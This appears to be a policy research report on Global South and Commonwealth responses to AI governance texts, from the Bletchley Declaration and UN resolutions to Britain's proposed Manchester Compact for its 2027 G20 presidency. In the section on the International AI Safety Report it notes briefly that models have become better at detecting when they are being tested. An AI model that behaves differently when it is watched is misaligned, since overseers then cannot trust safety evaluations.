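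| Later text | Britain's position | Commonwealth members that signed, out of 5 | Others that signed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Co-chair and signatory | 5 | 5 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Declined to sign | 5 | 5 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signatory | 4 | 7 |

The five members all signed in Paris, although Britain did not. If the Commonwealth connection made governments follow Britain, they should have been less willing to sign. Five countries are too few to rule out a modest effect, but these governments seem to have been more committed to the summit series than to Britain.

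Other Commonwealth members have joined Chinese and Indian projects without waiting for Britain. Pakistan, Brunei, Tanzania and Togo have signed the agreement founding China's AI organisation. India used its own summit to persuade at least six of the Commonwealth's small states to back its 2026 declaration: Botswana, Fiji, Gambia, Mauritius, Seychelles, and Trinidad and Tobago.

The clearest case of Commonwealth ties failing to win Britain votes is its dispute with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and then removed the inhabitants so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia. In May 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain withdraw within six months. Australia was the only other Commonwealth member to vote with Britain.

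The dispute over the Chagos Islands was about as hard a test of Commonwealth support as Britain could face, because Mauritius is also a member and the subject was colonial rule. An AI agreement would not involve a territorial dispute between members. Still, Britain had asked for support on something it cared about, and almost no Commonwealth members gave it. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius and lease back the base.

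### Scholarship on AI and colonialism

Academics who write about "AI colonialism" or "data colonialism" focus mostly on companies. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), argue that digital businesses take data from people's daily lives much as colonisers once took land and resources. They regard the United States and China as the main centres of this new form of power, so Britain is a secondary target of their criticism.

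*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, is closer to diplomacy because it objects to the dominance of rich countries in discussions of AI governance, as well as to the use of cheap labour to prepare data and the testing of new systems on vulnerable populations. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so some of this criticism came from inside Britain's best-known AI company. Lehuedé's complaint that Bletchley ignored the places that supply AI's labour and materials belongs to the same tradition.

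On this view, the small number of countries at Bletchley is a bigger problem than Britain's authorship of the declaration. If India or France had written it, Kenyan data labellers would have earned the same wages and the same companies would have owned the models. A British text that dealt with data and labour would answer more of the criticism than an Indian text that did not. The scholars speak only for themselves, and governments that borrow their vocabulary may still welcome the data centres and investment that the scholars criticise.

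### Disputes over slavery and reparations

Since 2014, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has had a ten-point plan for claiming reparations from Britain and other former slave-trading powers. In February 2026 its leaders ordered a review of a revised version, partly to prepare for the Antigua summit, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *CARICOM Leaders Strengthen Reparations Agenda* (2026). African governments support the campaign. Reparations were the theme of a joint summit of the African Union and CARICOM in September 2025, the St Vincent Times reported.

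In July 2026 a former British minister suggested that former colonies should repay Britain for its investment in them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called the idea "asinine", according to ABC News' *Barbados leader rejects ‘asinine’ claim by former UK minister* (2026). That March, Britain had abstained when the UN General Assembly passed Ghana's resolution describing the enslavement of Africans as the gravest crime against humanity.

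Burnham has taken a softer position than Starmer did. In Antigua he said he was open to a formal apology but ruled out payments. Britain agreed to a "structured, time-bound, inclusive and good-faith dialogue" with the affected parties, and the leaders welcomed this in their communiqué without setting a date. New Vision's *UK to hold talks on harms of slave trade* (2026), an AFP report, says that Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, hinted that an apology could come when Britain hosts the G20 leaders in 2027.

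Britain may therefore apologise for slavery at the G20 summit where it wants agreement on AI. An apology could improve the mood, especially with the African Union, which is a G20 member. It could also dominate the meeting if Caribbean and African governments found it inadequate. No Caribbean country is a G20 member, so Britain would have to invite some as guests or apologise in their absence.

### What officials have said about Britain's past and AI

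No government in the Global South appears to have said publicly that Britain's colonial past makes it unsuitable to write AI rules. Officials have made several related statements, but each leaves out the colonial past, Britain or AI.

- Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said that countries whose futures depend on international decisions "must have a meaningful voice in making them". In *Prime Minister of Antigua and Barbuda’s opening remarks for CHOGM 2026* he presents this as a general principle and illustrates it with conflict, debt and climate change.
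- Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian innovation minister, asked for small island states to be part of global AI initiatives from the outset, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), an article in a Bahamian newspaper. He warned that access to AI would mean little without the capacity to use it.
- CARICOM's ten-point plan includes technology transfer, on the grounds that colonial rule kept the Caribbean out of industrialisation. This is the nearest thing to an official link between colonial history and technology, but it dates from 2014 and concerns technology in general.
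- The Samoa communiqué covers both AI and reparations, in separate paragraphs that do not refer to each other.

Silence is often weak evidence of a government's opinion, as with the Paris refusal. It is somewhat stronger evidence here because many of these governments talk bluntly about colonialism when they want to. They raised slavery in Samoa against Britain's wishes, and again in Antigua with the king present. If they thought the same history disqualified Britain from writing AI rules, at least one of them might have said so in the three years since Bletchley.

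There are two reasons for caution. Most Commonwealth governments have never had to accept or refuse a British AI text, so they have had little occasion to object. And an official who resented British authorship might give a more diplomatic reason for objecting, such as a preference for the UN. Oweke, the former negotiator who said that many governments felt "burned" by rules others had designed, may have been describing a feeling with colonial roots, but he was not talking about Britain in particular.

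Surveys do not settle the matter, because pollsters seldom ask the right questions about Britain. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore runs one of the few regular polls that include officials. Its 2024 survey of 1,994 academics, businesspeople, civil servants and others in ten South-East Asian countries measured trust in China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States, but not in Britain. No published survey appears to have asked officials from the Global South whether they would trust Britain to draft AI rules. Polls about Britain's general popularity are a poor substitute, because someone can admire British universities and still dislike British foreign policy.

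### Shared law, language and universities

Some people expect the colonial connection to help Britain. Many Commonwealth countries have legal systems based on English common law and conduct government business in English, so their lawyers can read a British draft without translation and will recognise many of its concepts. British universities have also educated some of their ministers and officials, including Nigeria's Bosun Tijani. Commonwealth leaders made a similar argument about commerce in Samoa, where they referred to a "Commonwealth Advantage" in trade among members.

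Familiar legal language would matter most if the Compact became a treaty or set standards that countries had to write into national law. Regulators in Kenya and Singapore could then borrow from each other's statutes and court decisions. Such language matters much less for a voluntary declaration, which diplomats from any country can understand.

Britain shares this advantage with India and the United States, which also draft in English and have common-law systems. UN texts appear in English and five other languages. Some Commonwealth countries do not share the inheritance. Britain never colonised Rwanda or Mozambique, and Gabon and Togo, which joined in 2022, have legal systems influenced by France. Rwanda has still been one of the most active African governments in AI diplomacy, so a country evidently does not need common law to be active in it.

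Personal contacts are probably more useful. A minister who studied in Britain may take a British official's call or explain privately which clause their government objects to. This would help Britain adjust a draft, but it would not make a government accept terms it disliked. Nigeria, where Tijani was a minister, signed the Paris statement that Britain refused to sign.

### Barbados and the small states

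Barbados is the best indication of how these pressures might combine. It is a small Commonwealth state that was not at Bletchley, it became a republic in 2021, and its prime minister is among the most prominent supporters of reparations. On 23 November 2026, a week before Burnham proposed the Compact, Barbados co-hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown.

Mottley's position on control was close to Britain's. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she complained that small states often had no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them". She said only governments willing to legislate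 could rein in the concentration of power.

The summit called for UN members to start discussing a framework for managing AI's risks. António Guterres, the secretary-general, wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. These resemble three of the guardrails in Burnham's later proposal. The UN list also includes help for every country to carry out the measures, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity building. He cited a new brief from the UN's scientific panel, which found that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles.

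Britain had a chance to discuss this with Barbados beforehand, when Burnham met Mottley on 2 November, ahead of the Antigua summit (Prime Minister's Office, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados*, 2026). If they discussed AI, neither government appears to have publicised it much. Within a month, each had launched a separate proposal.

Barbados therefore seems unlikely to reject a British text over its main subject, and Mottley's quarrel with Britain over slavery has not stopped her from meeting its prime minister. She said her concern was that small states have too little say in the rules. The UN can meet that concern more easily than the Commonwealth, because every country belongs to it. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Leaders of small states are also paying more attention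 to AI. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The alternatives under discussion in London would not help much here. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain advance cooperation among middle powers, a group that by definition excludes Barbados and most other Commonwealth members. The Commonwealth could still help Britain consult these countries. Its Secretariat already works with small states on AI, and Britain could use it to show them a draft of the Compact in early 2027, while they could still change the wording. If Britain instead brings them a finished text and relies on old ties, it has little reason, given the record, to expect them to sign.

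## The AI texts Southern governments accepted, and who wrote them

Most Southern governments have never had to accept or refuse an AI text written by Britain, but nearly all have accepted AI texts written by others, including the United States, China and pairs of smaller countries working through the UN. Comparing these texts helps show whether governments mind who writes a text or care more about where they negotiate it and what it offers them.

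| Text | Who led the drafting | Forum | Support | Main content | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Summit, by invitation | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier risk | Author |
| Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | UN General Assembly | More than 120 co-sponsors; no vote | Safeguards, and AI for development | Co-sponsor |
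| Resolution on AI capacity building, July 2024 | China | UN General Assembly | More than 140 co-sponsors; no vote | Help for developing countries | Joined the consensus |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Access, sustainability and work | Declined to sign |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | Brazil, as chair | BRICS summit | Agreed by the group's leaders | Access, sovereignty and the UN's role | Not a member |
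| Resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | UN General Assembly | All 193 members; no vote | Two new UN bodies | Joined the consensus |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Summit | About 90 countries | Voluntary schemes for access and skills | Endorsed |

The levels of support are not directly comparable. When the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, no government has asked for one, but some may have disliked the text. Co-sponsors show slightly more support by adding their names to the proposal. Each government at a summit has to decide for itself whether to sign. None of the seven texts is legally binding.

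### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, which the assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. In it, governments called for help to close the digital divide and called on everyone to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Britain and China both co-sponsored the resolution.

China's resolution followed on 1 July. It dealt with capacity building, meaning help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure that countries need to use AI. The United States supported the resolution even though it also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing could cite against American controls on chip exports.

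Many of the co-sponsors must have been Southern governments. The UN's Western and Eastern European groups have about 52 members in total, counting the United States. Even if all of them had co-sponsored both texts, at least 68 sponsors of the American resolution and 88 sponsors of the Chinese one would have come from Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. A few of those, such as Japan, are rich countries. For comparison, 12 Southern governments signed at Bletchley.

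Dozens of Southern governments therefore sponsored both an American text and a Chinese text within four months. Evidently, they were not deterred by a great power's authorship, even when that power had obvious interests of its own. China attracted about 20 more sponsors than the United States, but the difference is small, and Chinese lobbying or the narrower subject of its text could explain it.

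The content of both resolutions suited their audience. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that many Southern countries put access to AI infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own regulations. Such a government gives up nothing by accepting a resolution that promises help with access, and it can quote the resolution when it asks for money.

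### How Costa Rica and Spain ran the 2025 negotiations

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss how to govern it. They left the details for later, including who would sit on the panel and who would choose its members. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on these questions. The talks were difficult and lasted months, according to Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*.

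UN facilitators are usually two ambassadors appointed by the president of the General Assembly. They write a first draft, listen to objections and revise the text until no government is willing to block it. Like a summit host, they draft the text, but they act for the whole membership and have less freedom to pursue their own country's agenda.

Successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) excluded military AI more explicitly. The second revised draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. By the third draft, the facilitators had added that the resolution did not cover military uses. In the fourth, dated 17 July, they extended this exclusion to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue, and the assembly kept that wording. It is unclear which governments asked for the change, but it removed a known source of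 disagreement, since India and China had both declined to sign the 2024 blueprint on military AI.

The assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), presented this as a sign of broad international support. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can describe a risk without telling governments how to respond.

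The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe AI, which was Britain's main concern at Bletchley, as well as capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Governments can spend the whole meeting on subjects other than safety.

Pairing a developed with a developing country is a rule throughout this system. The panel and every Dialogue have one co-chair from each, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. Such a pair might make a text easier to accept for several reasons. A government with a complaint can take it to the facilitator it trusts more. Both facilitators have to be satisfied with a draft before anyone else sees it, which should remove the clauses that either side would find most offensive. No single power can claim the result. Costa Rica and Spain also had less at stake than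 the United States or China, because they have no leading AI developers.

The evidence that pairing made the difference is weak, however. The UN uses pairs of facilitators for many large negotiations, including those on the Global Digital Compact, which Sweden and Zambia led. The American and Chinese resolutions passed without a vote and without a pair of facilitators. Costa Rica also belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, so it is not a typical developing country. Pairing may still have helped in 2025, because governments were creating permanent bodies and deciding who would control them, which is harder than just listing principles.

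The consensus ended in February 2026, when the assembly voted 117 to 2 for the secretary-general's list of panel members. The United States, which had let the resolution pass six months earlier, voted against, as did Paraguay. Shared drafting had produced a text that nobody blocked, but it had not persuaded the United States, home to the leading AI developers, to support the resulting panel.

### The BRICS leaders' statement

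Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, by which time the group had expanded to include Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders issued a separate statement on AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July, which Sun (2025) described in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, fair access to the technology and respect for national sovereignty.

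Brazil had argued in a concept note five months earlier that a few companies or countries should not control the development of AI, and had asked for rules under which "all nations – not just big corporations – have a voice", according to The Star's *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform* (2025). It also wanted governments to protect human rights and prevent algorithmic bias.

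Britain had no part in the BRICS leaders' statement, but its signatories Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates had all signed the Bletchley Declaration. The statement mostly covers different subjects, so they did not have to give up anything they had agreed at Bletchley. It is good evidence that, when no Western country takes part, these governments start with access and sovereignty and treat safety as one concern among several.

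It is weaker evidence of what the wider Global South wants, because BRICS leaders represent some of the largest and most powerful developing countries. A small state may worry as much about being left out of their rules as about being left out of Britain's.

### What governments said in Geneva about where to make rules

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three academics on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives nearly 170. Either figure is almost six times the number of countries at Bletchley.

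Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI (Group of 77, 2026). It said governance could not succeed if only those with the greatest technological capabilities shaped it. It accepted that human oversight, transparency and accountability were essential, but added that countries needed concrete support to put these principles into practice.

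The group clearly prefers the UN, which it calls "most legitimate", but its statement does not object to agreements made elsewhere. It wants member states to stay in charge, with "full respect for national sovereignty" and room to choose their own policies, and it does not ask the UN to write binding rules. Its four proposals for the UN's next steps concern capacity building, voluntary financing, practical partnerships and better coordination between UN bodies. A G77 member could support all of this and still sign a text that Britain had drafted for another forum.

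Brazil has done something similar with China. It belongs to the G77 and, as BRICS chair, wrote the UN's central role into the group's statement, yet in the same month as the Dialogue it became a founding member of China's AI organisation, which is independent of the UN. Brasil de Fato's headline on the signing, *Com Brasil e China, 29 países oficializam Organização Mundial de Cooperação* (2026), put Brazil beside China. Brazil's foreign ministry said the new body favours beneficial, safe, ethical and people-centred uses of AI, as reported in Farinelli's *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Brazil did not speak in the ministers' session on the Dialogue's second day, so the G77 statement and Brazil's own choices are the better guide to its position.

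The other ministers in that session differed on how much they wanted from the UN. Their remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

- India called the UN the world's foremost platform for reaching consensus. It named human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse as the foundations of responsible governance.
- Pakistan wanted "a voice in writing the rules" for countries that had only just started to develop AI, and backed a proposed global fund.
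- Indonesia asked for rules that work together without being identical, and summed up its position as "capacity before compliance".
- Mali asked for an international framework with clear rules, including a sovereign right for Southern countries to control their data.
- Bahrain said it was leading early work towards a study of a global AI treaty, with an intergovernmental body called the Digital Cooperation Organization.
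- Malawi complained that poor countries had to meet the same high standards as everyone else without the money or electricity to do so.

Bahrain and Mali went furthest towards firm international rules, and Indonesia was the most cautious. Indonesia's slogan matters for any agreement on frontier AI because it implies that help comes first and duties come later. Malawi's complaint is about cost. A government can agree that independent experts should test AI systems and still be unable to pay for the tests.

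The South Centre, a Geneva research body founded by developing countries, made the most direct objection to exclusive forums in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It said that a "handful of large economies alone" could not decide how to govern AI. This objection applies to the G20 as well as to the summits, though the G20 includes several large Southern countries and the African Union.

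Participants also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements of the G77, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their approach in human rights law. The article concludes that the subject divides governments. They do not divide along North-South lines, however. Uruguay delivered the G77's statement and then mentioned human rights in its own, and India, Indonesia and Mozambique also endorsed them. The G77 probably left them out because its members disagree, not because most of them object. A drafter who wants every G77 member to sign might also leave them out, but would then lose language that many Southern governments willingly use.

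Britain sent Seema Malhotra, its minister for the Indo-Pacific, who told the Dialogue that the UN had "an indispensable role" in helping countries use AI for their own development. She said the UN should provide shared evidence, maintain common principles and help countries get support. She spent much of her time on British-funded AI labs and African languages, and did not mention frontier AI or loss of control. The previous month, according to UK Parliament, a British minister had listed the UN alongside the summits, the G7 and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes as channels for cooperation on AI. Britain supports the UN process but has not treated the UN as the main place to make rules on frontier AI.

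The United States' position was further from the G77's. Its representative said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that could adapt quickly enough, and offered to share American technology through bilateral deals.

The Dialogue also has a practical weakness in its funding. In *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* (2025), Alden and Chan, two researchers at the London School of Economics, contrast the UN's "universal governance" with the "club governance" of the G7. They warn that a club can split the world into rival blocs, but also that the new UN bodies could be ineffective without proper funding. Money already affects who can attend. The 2025 resolution leaves travel support for delegates from developing countries to voluntary donations, and in April 2026 the Group of 77 asked for such support.

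The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should produce something closer to a negotiated text. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Southern governments will then have a UN text to work on midway through Britain's G20 presidency. During the UN's 2027–28 session, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

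### The International AI Safety Report

Britain also runs the scientific report it commissioned at Bletchley, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, independent researchers write it, and a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute organises their work. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

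For the first full edition, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. Thirteen of those countries are in the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. These are the 12 Southern signatories of the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico. China took part even though it had twice stayed out of agreements on testing frontier models.

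The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. So while a diplomat who dislikes a sentence in a declaration can insist on vaguer wording, the report's writers can describe the competing views and say how strong the evidence is for each, as they do on the likelihood of humans losing control of AI. The interim version also recorded an objection from one adviser, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who worried that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

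The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as covering three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In 2025, the systemic risks category included chapters on the global divide in AI research, the concentration of the market in a few companies, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. In 2026, the writers kept the three categories but concentrated on new risks from the most capable models. They dropped those five chapters, kept one on jobs and added one on human autonomy. They also reported that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable. They estimated that less than a tenth of the population used AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

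The subjects that no longer have their own chapters include some that Southern governments raise most often, especially the research divide and market concentration. The UN panel has taken these up. The G77 told the Dialogue that the panel's preliminary report confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries", including the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. This could become a sensible division of labour, with the British-run report covering frontier risks and the UN panel covering AI's wider effects. It could also give Southern governments less reason to read the British-run report.

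The United States nominated an adviser for the first full edition but did not back the second, in 2026. Southern governments still took part in the British-run project, so their interest in it does not seem to depend on American involvement.

The report is fairly good evidence that Southern governments will work with a British secretariat when the subject is science, the chair is not British and the result is not binding. Thirteen of them nominated experts, and none is known to have complained publicly about the secretariat's location. But nominating an expert is an even smaller commitment than signing a declaration. The government does not have to agree with the findings, and through its nominee it sees drafts early and has some chance to improve them. Nearly all the Southern participants were also at Bletchley, so the report provides little evidence about the more than 100 developing countries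 that were not.

It is also impossible to tell which of the three conditions matters. Bengio's reputation may have reassured governments that would have distrusted a British official, or they may have cared only that the report created no duties. The UN panel suggests that some governments wanted more than a foreign chair. They agreed to create a second scientific body less than two years after Britain commissioned the first, and let the General Assembly appoint its members. In Geneva, the G77 praised the new panel and did not mention the British-run report.

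### Which features go with broad acceptance

None of the seven texts in the comparison imposes binding obligations, so the lack of obligations can't explain why some attracted more support than others, though it may well be necessary for broad support. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements. No drafter has yet offered Southern governments a text with binding obligations, so it is unknown whether they would accept one.

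Texts with substantial development content have drawn the most Southern support. The American and Chinese resolutions, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration all gave prominence to access or skills, and all drew more Southern support than the Bletchley Declaration. The mandates of the UN's two new bodies also include development. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned development too, but it was not the main subject.

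A UN forum brings the widest support, partly because every member state is present and one that does nothing counts as part of the consensus. India got about 90 countries to endorse its declaration outside the UN, which suggests that an open invitation and undemanding content can win much of the same support. A UN forum does not guarantee agreement either. India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which dealt with military limits and offered little to developing countries.

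Shared authorship seems to matter less than its supporters claim. Costa Rica and Spain led the drafting of one widely accepted text, and France and India co-chaired the summit that produced another. But the United States, China and India each led a text alone, and those texts were accepted at least as widely. Sharing the drafting may matter more when a text creates institutions or duties, because governments then have more to lose from a clause they did not expect.

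British authorship does not seem to have been a handicap. The Bletchley declaration was backed by only 28 countries because Britain had invited few, but every government represented there signed it. By that measure Bletchley did better than Paris, where Britain and the United States attended but declined to sign.

These conclusions rest on seven texts whose features tend to occur together. All three UN resolutions, for example, are non-binding, open to everyone and concerned with development, so it is hard to say which of these features won support. The political setting has also changed. The two 2024 resolutions date from Joe Biden's presidency, and interest in AI has since grown everywhere. The comparison omits drafts that failed before anyone saw them, which makes agreement look easier than it is. A British-written text at the UN and a Southern-written text with real obligations would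 be the most useful cases, but neither exists.

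## The Manchester Compact and Britain's 2027 G20 presidency

The Manchester Compact will be a new British-written text for Southern governments to respond to, although Britain has so far published only an outline. Britain wants the G20 to agree to it. China, India and Brazil are full members of the G20, so they do not need the British invitation they needed for Bletchley, and each can delay a text it dislikes.

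### The "honest broker" pitch

In September 2026, before the Compact had a name, Burnham told reporters on the eve of the UN General Assembly that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China. He added that the expertise of its AI Security Institute could help it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

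In his speech to the assembly on 22 September, he called for governments to respond to AI as they had to the 2008 financial crisis, by agreeing on common principles through the G20 and then putting them into practice at home (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He promised the Labour Party conference a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By early November he was admitting that it would be hard to design controls that both Washington and Beijing would accept, according to *2027年G20峰會主題將是制定人工智能全球標準* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik of a report in The Economist.

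Burnham offered to mediate between the big powers. China was the only Global South government he named among Britain's useful relationships. His claim to be a neutral mediator has become harder to defend, since he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech, and the cyber dispute with China followed in November.

### What Britain has proposed

Burnham announced the Compact on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He was worried about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. His core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The UK Prime Minister's Office published four guardrails to go with it:

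- **Human control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Disclosure:** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- **Independent checks:** Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Beneficial use:** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from bad actors.

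A government could fairly easily write incident reporting or independent checks into law, but "AI does what we want" is more of a goal, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for the most capable systems. The outline would not require developers to hold licences, limit computing power or ban self-improving AI, and it offers no money to developing countries.

The Compact's legal form is still undecided. Downing Street called it an "international agreement" without saying whether it would be a treaty or a declaration. Burnham's comparison with 2008 suggests a political commitment that each country would implement through its own rules. A treaty would take longer to come into force.

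When Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London in 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and promotes common standards but cannot compel its members to follow them. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa got seats on it, which they had not had on its predecessor. Britain's outline does not include a similar board for AI, a more ambitious step that would give the large Southern countries a permanent part in writing standards.

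Britain has not yet passed such rules itself. Burnham told the MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan overstated the law.

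The AI Security Institute still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and Koopman reports that Anthropic declined to let it test the company's latest model before release. A foreign government could reasonably ask why it should promise independent checks that Britain does not yet require.

### The path to the Manchester summit

| When | Event | Relevance to the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 leaders' summit in Miami | The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards beforehand |
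| Later in December 2026 | Britain takes over the presidency | Britain starts to set the agenda and draft texts |
| May 2027 | Second UN Global Dialogue in New York | Governments work on common understandings about AI, with the G77 well represented |
| 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Another possible place to discuss the standards |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders' summit in Manchester | Britain wants leaders to agree the Compact |

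Britain's first task will be to get the G20 to agree on technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The institute has only weeks to publish the details before Miami. It is unclear whether Britain is consulting other members first. If it isn't, they will start by reacting to a British draft, though Downing Street described the standards as "for discussion", so there should be time to change them.

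The timetable may also move. Burnham told MPs that AI was developing so fast that governments might have to apply safeguards before the Manchester summit. Barker (2026) judges in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, given Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline "could shift dramatically". An earlier start would be hardest on governments with few AI specialists, which would have less time to study the standards and might end up joining a system that richer countries had already put into operation.

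### How the G20 differs from Bletchley

The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the EU and the African Union. Eight of the countries belong to the Global South if China counts: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Türkiye is again arguable. The African Union joined in 2023 and has 55 member states, so nearly every African government will be represented at least indirectly, unlike at Bletchley.

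G20 leaders agree their texts by consensus, so Indonesia can hold up a sentence just as the United States can. Britain will write the first draft, but the leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, will then negotiate it line by line. At Bletchley, by contrast, Britain could still publish the declaration if a government refused to sign it.

Chan and Alden argue that the G20 has leverage over AI because its members include both the main developers and many of the largest markets. In 2019 its leaders backed non-binding AI principles that drew on the OECD's and covered transparency, safety and accountability. China and India have therefore already accepted general language close to the Compact's.

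Discussions of AI in the G20 have been fairly cooperative. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. But he thinks the documents leave economic power largely unexamined, a subject many Southern governments want to discuss.

In practice, the G20 does not always need every member's agreement to adopt a declaration. The United States boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. South Africa insisted that the text "cannot be renegotiated", according to *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Members can also record their disagreements in a declaration. The 2022 Bali declaration noted that most members condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were other views.

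Britain could try either method, but the Johannesburg approach would suit the Compact badly. A declaration on development is still useful without American support, but an agreement to control frontier AI would leave out most of the leading developers if the United States did not join.

### South Africa and the guest list

President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. The G20 has no procedure for expelling members, so South Africa is still a member and Britain would only have to start inviting it again. It is unclear whether Britain has promised to do so.

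Some South African researchers hope that Britain will repair the G20. The SAIIA article urges Britain to be a "bridge builder" and reports that many people at meetings of G20 and BRICS think tanks in November 2025 were already looking ahead to the British presidency. These researchers were not speaking for the South African government.

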